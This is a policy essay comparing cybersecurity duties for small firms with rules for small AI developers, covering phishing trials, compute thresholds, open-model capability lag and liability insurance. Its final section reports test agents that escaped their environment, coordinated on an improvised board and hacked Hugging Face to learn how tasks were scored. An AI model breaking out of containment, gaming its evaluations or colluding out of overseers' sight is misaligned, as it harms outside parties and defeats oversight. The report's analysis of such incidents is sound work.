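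These warnings also raise awareness of a risk, but software delivers them when someone has to decide, so nobody has to remember a lesson from months ago. The 64% is probably close to a best case, because the company attached a warning to every fake email these groups received. A real filter can only warn about emails it recognises as suspicious, and it will miss some.

Two later trials also give little support to training. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 people at an American financial technology company and found that training had no significant effect on how often they clicked on or reported phishing emails. Click rates were again clearly higher for hard emails (15%) than for easy ones (7%). According to Ho and colleagues' summary, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and colleagues, 2024) found that training brought a small improvement,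 but employees who got only an email warning about the consequences of failing another test did just as well. The benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the lesson, in which case a small firm could get most of it for free.

Some evidence does support training. Ho and colleagues cite many laboratory studies in which training helped people recognise phishing, and a study of 7,089 organisations in South Korea in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But laboratory volunteers often spend several minutes on the material, and the Korean organisations weren't assigned their training at random, so those that train more may also do more to protect themselves in other ways.

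The design of the training can matter as well. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university staff. About 20% of people who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. They attributed most of this gap to lasting differences between people, and the remaining 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points to the click and the training page that followed it. That effect largely disappeared when the page used emotional or rule-of-thumb messages or urged people to report suspicious emails, while pages that pointed out the clues in the email slightly increased it. This wasn't a randomised trial, so these findings on design need further testing.

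It is unclear how far these results apply to a firm of ten, because all the trials took place in large organisations. The owner of a small firm could sit down with the staff for an hour, which they would find harder to ignore than a web page. Ho and colleagues say they can't rule out that live, individual teaching would work much better. But a small firm has fewer people to report suspicious emails. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, so many people reported them that the IT department could have spotted a new campaign within minutes. In a firm of ten, someone may click before anyone reports the email.

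Even perfect phishing training would not prevent most breaches. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was the largest single source of breaches, at 16%. They conclude that an organisation with limited resources would probably do better to spend them on technical protection, such as physical security keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. They tested neither in their trial.

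### Evidence from Cyber Essentials

The UK has run Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme based on technical protection, since 2014. To be certified, an organisation has to meet requirements in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and security updates. Staff training is not one of them. The organisation assesses itself and a board member signs off the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

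The most thorough assessment is the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from the consultancy Pye Tait. It includes surveys of 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that had never had one. Most of the answers are opinions. For example, 82% of the certified group were confident that the controls protected them against common threats.

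The evaluation also cites two more objective figures. A 2015 study by Such and colleagues found that the controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities originating from the internet, though this measures vulnerabilities, not successful attacks. The other figure is that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. The UK minister for cybersecurity gave a newer figure of 92% in an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and the same figure appears in the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*.

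A drop of 80% or 92% is far larger than anything in the training trials, but the comparison isn't fair because certificates weren't assigned at random, and organisations that seek one may already be more careful than the rest. DSIT acknowledges this and says it is extremely difficult to separate the effect of the scheme from other causes. The data also don't isolate the effect of technical controls, because 76% of certified organisations said they had taken further precautions, and staff training was one of the examples they gave. The insurance data are therefore consistent with the view that technical controls provide most of the protection, but they don't prove it.

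In the survey, organisations that had never held a certificate rated their own understanding of cybersecurity about as highly as certified ones did. DSIT suspects that the uncertified organisations were overconfident, partly because some certified ones said in interviews that the process had shown them weaknesses they hadn't noticed. Certified organisations were also more worried about an attack (5.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.7), and 85% of them said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks.

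For many of these organisations, awareness seems to have come after the controls, or along with them. The largest group, 35%, said they got their first certificate mainly because government contracts required it. This reverses Garrone's order, since the firm changed its settings to meet a customer's demand and learned in the process what had been wrong with them.

But very few small firms have gone through this process. By early 2023, the scheme had certified 31% of large British businesses but only 3.8% of small ones and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. Joseph Jarnecki of the think tank RUSI told the site that some results were promising but pointed to the low take-up.

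### What small firms do now

The latest British figures come from DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers 2,112 businesses interviewed between August and December 2025, including 1,154 with fewer than ten employees. Phishing was by far the most common kind of attack, and 38% of businesses had noticed at least one attempt in the past year.

Only 19% of businesses had run any staff training or awareness activities, the same as a year earlier. Technical controls were much more common. For instance, 81% had up-to-date malware protection, and 74% had firewalls and kept backups in the cloud. Among businesses with fewer than ten staff, the share that required two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in a year.

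So very small firms can adopt an important technical control quickly while training stays flat across all businesses. The survey doesn't explain why, but software suppliers and IT contractors may be responsible for much of the increase. The share of very small businesses with an outside cybersecurity provider rose from 39% to 44% over the same year. Among all businesses, 24% reported controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, while only 17% had heard of the scheme.

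Fewer businesses know their own exposure than have the basic controls in place. Only 30% had carried out a risk assessment that covered cybersecurity, and among those with 10 to 49 staff the share fell from 48% to 41% in a year. By contrast, 72% of businesses said that cybersecurity was a high priority for their senior managers, though in small firms the person answering is often a senior manager, so this is partly a self-assessment. Most managers therefore already know in a general way that attacks are a danger, but many do not know where their own firm is vulnerable.

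European figures for staff awareness look better, but telling staff about their security obligations takes less effort than training them. According to EU Reporter's *Awareness of ICT security issues rising in enterprises*, 60% of EU firms with ten or more employees made their staff aware of these obligations in 2024, up from 58.3% in 2022. National figures ranged from 31.7% in Greece to 77.5% in Czechia. The figures also leave out firms with fewer than ten people, which are a large part of Garrone's audience.

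### Awareness as an entry point

Garrone has a good reply to much of this evidence. Garrone describes awareness as a starting point that "complements—rather than replaces—formal compliance", and five of the model's seven steps come after awareness and training. A trial in which training alone achieves little doesn't refute a programme that goes on to multi-factor authentication and updates.

The low take-up of Cyber Essentials also supports Garrone's argument. A technical scheme can't protect firms that have never heard of it, and owners who see no danger have little reason to pay for a certificate. Someone has to persuade these owners to begin, and an awareness campaign is a fairly cheap way for a government to try.

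This reply works well for step 1. The accounting firm can't protect all its accounts until it knows which ones it has, and an inventory might take an afternoon. Cyber Essentials offers some indirect support, since organisations found weaknesses when the process required them to look.

It is less convincing as a reason to put staff training second. Garrone cites research on security fatigue, people's tendency to give up when security demands too much attention, and concludes that a small firm should stick to simple, repeated behaviours such as multi-factor authentication, updates and backups. But these are technical controls, and updates and backups need almost no action from staff once automated. If attention is scarce, a firm should start with the measures that need the least of it.

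A direct test would randomly assign small firms to take the same steps in different orders, then count incidents. It would have to be large because, as DSIT notes, a firm may go for years without a successful attack and may not want to disclose one. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence favours a modified order for the accounting firm. The firm would first list its systems and accounts, then turn on multi-factor authentication, automatic updates and backups. Staff training would come after that, except for an occasional reminder and the rule about confirming bank details by phone.

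## Does a smaller developer mean a smaller risk?

A ten-person accounting firm can start with a few cheap security steps because a break-in there mostly hurts the firm and its clients. Lighter duties for small AI developers rest on a similar assumption, that their models will be too weak to do much damage. The assumption largely holds for the newest capabilities, but most measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that cheaper or freely downloadable models roughly match those capabilities in less than a year.

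### Why computing power has tracked capability

Developers have made models more capable mainly by giving them more parameters and more training text, both of which take more computation. Performance improves with training compute in fairly regular patterns called scaling laws. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that, because training a leading model costs millions of dollars, a compute threshold lets regulators target potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies. They recommend it only as a first filter, because compute doesn't track every risk and better algorithms could reduce the compute an advanced model needs.

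Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how strong the link is. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared each one's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this equation, where *y* is the share of correct answers and *C* is training compute:

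ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + β × log *C* + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures techniques that the whole field picked up over time, the developer term captures what one company does better than others, and the remainder captures whatever is specific to a single model. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% correct answers to about 69%.

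Compute explained 77% of the performance of the top model in the first year of the data and 88% for the top model at the end, which used almost 5,000 times as much compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. A regulator can therefore use a model's training compute to judge fairly well whether it could be the best in the world, but the figure is much less useful for ranking the rest, where small developers' models usually fall.

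### How smaller developers catch up

One reason is that training has become more efficient. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses. Among major developers, that amount fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000. The second figure reflects a few exceptional models, since small developers on average got less out of their compute than any of the major ones. A score of 15% is also low, so neither figure shows how fast the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is falling.

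Models nearer the frontier have also needed less compute over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 126 on it. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used a fifth as much compute and scored 146. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months before Kimi K2.5, scored 150 with about eleven times the compute, though Epoch AI labels that compute estimate speculative.

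Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its training run would have cost a little under $90 million at the price Arcee paid for computation, not counting earlier experiments. Some of the start-ups a16z describes spend more than that on training in their first year.

Some of this efficiency comes from larger models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The weaker model gets part of the benefit of the strong model's expensive training run, but its compute total doesn't include that run. In an example listed by Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with about 33 billion parameters, got 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of Qwen2.5 that it had trained on the outputs of its own much larger R1 model, and the score rose to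 62%.

A developer can distil a larger model without its owner's permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models improved. Anthropic also says that distillation is generally legitimate and that laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

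A small developer can also fine-tune an openly released model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The Beijing company Z.ai showed in August 2026 how much further training can add. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all the gains came from post-training, the stages that follow the main training run. The score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected". Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so another company with enough chips and skill could have tried the same thing. The model card doesn't include the amount of compute Z.ai used, which may have been large.

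Finally, people can use more computation when they run a model. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that much of the cost of newer reasoning models comes from answering each query, which a count of training compute does not include. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitGym, another set of attack-building tasks, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 solved 36 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit on each and 70 with a six-hour limit. This computation is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

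### How long the lead lasts

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. Large companies such as Alibaba, Google and OpenAI release open models too, so this comparison doesn't separate small companies from large ones. But any company with enough chips can download an open model and build on it, so open models' lag behind closed ones is roughly the longest that a small developer has to wait for a given capability.

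A common method is to pick a score, find the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, and count the months between their releases. *How far behind are open models?* did this for 17 benchmarks, eight of which have unpublished questions. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own hacking tests and matched each open model with the earlier closed model that performed most like it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* makes a similar comparison using a separate index of cyber skills.

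| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
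| AISI | January–September 2025 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models on one gaming graphics card and the best models of any size | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4–14) |

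The lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. A likely reason is that some developers of open models tune them to the public tests, which makes the models look better than they are.

The figure for consumer hardware has the same problem. Epoch AI looked at models that run on a single graphics card costing less than $2,500. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

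Open models have also become more useful outside tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an industry newsletter, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work after its release in January 2025. By August 2026, they judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in sales.

A model can catch up in general ability and still be well behind in a dangerous skill. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But in Z.ai's tests, Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench,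 while the best closed model scored 78%. Epoch AI's October figure for the cyber lag falls within Amodei's range.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, when it was probably the most capable open model. To compare what the models could do at their best, CAISI tested the closed models without the outer layer of safeguards that normally blocks some requests. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI.

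| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks based on known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was within nine points of the best closed model on both science tests, but it scored well under half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI separately reached the same conclusion using 70 short hacking tasks.

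AISI also had models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network attack than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. It seems that a cheap model can have many of the skills needed for a long attack and still fail to carry one out.

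Each attempt costs little, though. A full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that does well there might still fail against a well-protected company.

GLM-5.3 made these results out of date within weeks. Its 54.4% on ExploitBench in August was close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, a closed model from April. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI set up the test differently, and GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in Z.ai's version than in CAISI's. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws rather than exploiting them, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for the best closed model.

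Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

There is much less evidence on biology. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the tests measured safeguards rather than ability. The science scores suggest that GLM-5.2 has nearly as much general scientific knowledge as the best closed models, but they don't show whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about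 other capabilities.

Z.ai is also an awkward example of a small developer. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the limit in California's law, but its market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026. The technical report on its GLM-5 model lists well over a hundred authors. None of the open models that AISI and CAISI tested came from a firm as small as Arcee. The tests are therefore evidence that a company with modest revenue can get within months of the frontier and that others can then download its models, but not that a team of 30 could get that close by itself.

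### Why small developers may still pose less risk

So far, rich companies have been the first to develop each new capability. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of its general index since 2023. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The gap with a firm like Arcee is far larger. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or Arcee's entire $20 million budget about every four and a half hours.

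Catching up could also become harder for low-budget developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how they approach the frontier and assumes that everyone benefits from better hardware and algorithms. If leading companies keep their best techniques secret, low-budget models could improve much more slowly than the paper predicts.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. But it expected only about 11 models released in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. It assumed that run would use a $200 billion computing cluster. Most of the 235 models would therefore be far behind the leaders in compute.

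These forecasts extrapolate trends from a May 2025 dataset and don't count post-trained versions of the same base model separately. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would count as one model, even though GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

The lag also reduces the risk. If a capability appears first in a closed model, defenders can use that model to find and fix weaknesses before a comparable open one arrives. AISI calls this preparation time, and estimated in July that defenders have four to seven months of it. A developer that is half a year behind adds less danger than the first one would have, provided defenders have used the time.

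Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 also found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak reassurance, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only in mid-August and a poll of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies.

### Which harms grow with the number of users

Some harms grow roughly in proportion to use, and for these a small developer usually poses a smaller risk because it has fewer users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 conversations. That is about one case a year at 10,000 conversations a month, and a thousand cases a month at 100 million. Privacy leaks and biased hiring recommendations scale in much the same way. Maldonado notes that other laws deal with discrimination and data misuse, and that they apply to how people use a system rather than how developers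 build it.

One user could be enough to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The chance that at least one user attempts a serious attack grows with the number of users, just as the chance of a phishing click grows with the number of staff. If each user independently has a one-in-a-million probability of trying, the chance is about 0.1% with 1,000 users and 63% with a million. A small user base therefore lowers the risk if attackers are as common among one model's users as among another's. They may not be, because a determined attacker would look for a model that is capable enough and easy to misuse, and might well choose a little-known one.

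A developer that releases a model with open weights doesn't know how many users the model has. GLM-5.3's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, but thousands of people could use a single downloaded copy, and many copies may never be used.

The number of users is also a poor guide to the risk of harmful manipulation, because one person with one account can write messages for millions of readers. A loss of control doesn't require any customers, since it could happen while the developer is still testing the model or using it for its own work.

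## What changes when the danger lies in the model?

Cybersecurity rules for small firms can rely partly on self-interest, because a firm that neglects its passwords usually suffers for it. But a small AI developer could lose very little if a model it released helped someone attack a hospital. If the model's weights (its trained parameters) are public by then, nobody can take them back.

### Who bears the loss

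*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out economists' standard model of how much a firm should spend on security. The firm in the model has one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. If it spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability *v* and its expected loss is *vL*, where *L* is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability of an attack.

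Spending an amount *z* on security makes an attack less likely to succeed. One of the functions Gordon and Loeb studied has this simple form:

breach probability = *v* / (*az* + 1)

Here *a* measures how much protection each euro buys. If *a* is 0.001, the first €1,000 halves the probability, and it takes another €2,000 to halve it again. The firm wants the lowest total of security spending and remaining expected loss:

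total cost = *z* + *vL* / (*az* + 1)

The total is lowest when the last euro spent prevents exactly one euro of expected loss, which gives:

best *z* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*

Suppose a firm would bear the whole cost of being hacked, and its expected loss is €40,000. With *a* = 0.001, it should spend about €5,300, which cuts the expected loss to about €6,300.

Now suppose the danger is misuse of an AI model. The developer again expects to lose €40,000, but the expected harm to everyone, including the developer, is €4 million. Society would do best if the developer spent about €62,200 on precautions. A developer that considers only its own loss still spends only €5,300, which leaves about €632,000 of expected harm instead of €63,000. Another €57,000 of precautions would reduce expected harm by about ten times that amount.

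These numbers are only an illustration, and the formula depends on strong assumptions. Gordon and Loeb assume a single period, a single threat and a firm that cares only about average outcomes. In their model, the firm can make attacks less likely to succeed but not less frequent, and each extra euro buys less protection than the one before. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities.

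They also say the model isn't meant for catastrophic losses, because people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe. If a misused AI model could cause one, €62,200 is probably too low, even if the other numbers are right.

The formula also leaves out how attackers respond to a firm's defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models the attacker's choices as well as the defender's, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than in Gordon and Loeb's model.

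The formula also assumes that even the first euro buys some protection, because the firm already has basic security in place. This assumption matters especially for small AI developers, because a test for dangerous capabilities may need specialists and several weeks before it produces any useful result. In the example, the best security spending leaves the firm about €28,400 better off than spending nothing. If a safety programme had a fixed cost above that, a developer considering only its own losses would skip it, even though society would gain almost €3.9 million before subtracting the fixed cost.

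Ordinary cyberattacks also hurt outsiders, so the difference is one of degree. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that firms may rationally spend too little on cybersecurity because others bear part of the damage. A Bank of Canada paper, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, reaches a similar conclusion for firms whose clients can't see how much they spend on security. In its model, a regulator can fix this by either setting a minimum level of security or making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on clients.

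NIS2 takes the first approach when it covers an 8-person DNS provider because a failure could harm others. The second approach, making the firm pay, works poorly when the firm has little money.

### When the firm can't pay

Courts could in principle close the gap between €5,300 and €62,200 by holding developers liable for the harm their models cause. A developer liable for all of that harm would count the full €4 million as its own expected loss.

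But a firm can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines an injurer as "judgment proof" if it can't fully pay what a court orders. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so takes too little care. An injurer with very few assets may take none.

Suppose the €4 million in the example above comes from a 1% chance of causing €400 million in harm. A developer with €10 million in assets can lose at most €10 million, so its expected liability is only €100,000. According to the formula, it would spend €9,000 on precautions, about a seventh of the best amount for society, even though the law makes it liable for all the harm.

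Shavell found that a negligence rule works better than strict liability, under which an injurer must pay whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts set the standard of care at €62,200, a developer with €10 million in assets would still rather ignore it, because its precautions and remaining expected liability would total only €19,000 if it did. The rule would begin to work for developers with assets of about €100 million, a quarter of the possible harm. It would also require courts to know what proper care is for an AI model.

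Fines have the same weakness. The 8-person DNS provider faces a maximum fine of at least €10 million, but any amount beyond what the firm owns adds no deterrence.

(Shavell mentions a possible exception in a later article. Money a firm spends on safety is money it can no longer lose in court, which makes safety cheaper for a firm close to its limit. In theory, a poor firm could even spend too much.)

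In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, partly because much of their value lies in algorithms, reputation and skilled staff. Victims can't collect compensation from employees' skills, and Californian employees are free to leave for a competitor.

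Trout's figures are out of date. Trout listed Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $2 billion, among the start-ups that might not survive, but Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. The argument applies much better to small developers. If Arcee's recent funding round raised $150 million, that would cover less than 1% of a $20 billion judgment.

### Would insurance solve the problem?

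Insurance lets a firm pay for far more harm than its own assets could cover, but small firms have little reason to buy enough of it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 in assets insures against the full $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can address this by requiring insurance, as most American states do for car owners.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so they have to take more of the possible harm into account when deciding whether to start the activity.

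Compulsory insurance's effect on precautions depends on whether the insurer can observe changes in risk. If it can tell that the risk has fallen by a tenth of a percentage point, it can cut the premium by $500, while an uninsured person would gain only $100 from the same improvement. If it can't tell, the policyholder pays the same premium whether or not the risk falls, and has less to lose from an accident than someone without insurance. Compulsory insurance may then make people less careful than they would be without it.

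The biggest obstacle for AI is probably that an insurer can't easily check whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined user, or how much a given test lowers the risk, whereas it can check whether an accounting firm uses multi-factor authentication. *Operational Agency* (2026) offers a more hopeful forecast, in which AI liability insurance develops as cyber insurance did, with premiums tied to specific safety practices. For that to happen, someone first has to establish which practices work.

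So far, the insurance market has developed mainly around smaller losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material from insurers. Some insurers advertise cover for invented answers or for models that become less accurate over time, while others now exclude losses from generative AI. The study records what insurers say they cover, which may be more than they would pay for.

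They consider the clearest new problem to be dependence on a few foundation models, general-purpose models that many businesses build on. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from many customers can then pay for the few who have accidents. If a widely used model fails, many customers could claim at once. This matters less for a small developer with few users, unless other companies build products on its open-weight model.

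Ordinary insurance policies are also of little use against a catastrophe. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions include some of the worst things a misused model could help someone do.

Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which could gain business from some forms of compulsory insurance. The proposal is designed for a few major developers. Trout expects insurers to make smaller firms reliably better able to pay damages they owe, but a laboratory of 30 people might not be able to afford the premium. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can exclude poorer firms even when their activity is worth more than the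 harm it risks. A minimum asset requirement could exclude even firms that could afford the premium.

Shavell discusses other remedies that don't require the firm to be rich. A court could make a parent company pay, or a government could set safety rules and check that firms follow them before any harm occurs. These rules suit small developers better than large fines do, but they work only if the regulator knows what to require.

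### What a firm can undo

After an attack, the accounting firm can restore its files from a backup, change its passwords and install the update that fixes the vulnerability. The interruption may be expensive, but the firm can usually return to normal. Some harm is permanent even in ordinary cybersecurity, because the firm cannot make a client's stolen tax records private again.

If an attacker steals a model's weights, the developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft for some time. The thief can run the model without the filters or account checks in the developer's service. If the developer publishes the weights itself, anyone can do the same. The developer can't switch off stolen or published copies.

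*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI development with nuclear power, healthcare and cybersecurity. One lesson it takes from cybersecurity is that developers should have a duty to patch their products. This duty would work well for a model that people can use only through the developer's service, because the developer can add a filter for every user overnight.

Patching works much less well for open weights. The developer can publish a safer version, but users decide whether to switch. Most users of ordinary software want the patch because it protects them from attackers, but someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to keep the old version. A model-sharing site can delete its own copy, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

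So the timing of a check matters more for a developer of open models than for a waste company. NIS2's after-the-fact supervision can work for a waste company because an inspector who arrives after a first incident can still prevent the next one. An inspector would arrive too late to stop the release of a model with dangerous capabilities and public weights, though the developer could still learn from the mistake before publishing its next model.

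Releasing a harmless model can't be undone either, so irreversibility alone doesn't show that a model needs strict controls. The extra danger also depends on what else is available. If a comparable open model would have appeared four months later anyway, the main effect of the release is that defenders have four months less to prepare.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model caused harm during testing. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models running as agents, which can take actions on a computer. Some of them broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

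Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed much of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get passing scores on tasks that were often impossible to solve as intended.

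OpenAI wrote in its technical report that most of the activity came from an internal research model it never intended to release. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products, but an attacker got into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. A law that applied only after a model went on sale, or only to developers with high revenue, might not cover the same event at a start-up.

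The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. A duty like NIS2's, to report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, would have helped little during that week. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from one of these tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

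OpenAI has far more people to watch its systems than a laboratory with 30 staff. A small developer would probably run fewer agents at once than the tens of thousands in OpenAI's tests, but it might have nobody reading the alerts at the weekend.

The investigation has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but they couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A commenter on the copy of the report posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, denied that it was truly independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and can decide whether the researchers get access again. However, OpenAI's own report confirms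 the basic sequence of events.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't appear to be isolated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, though probably very few were as serious.

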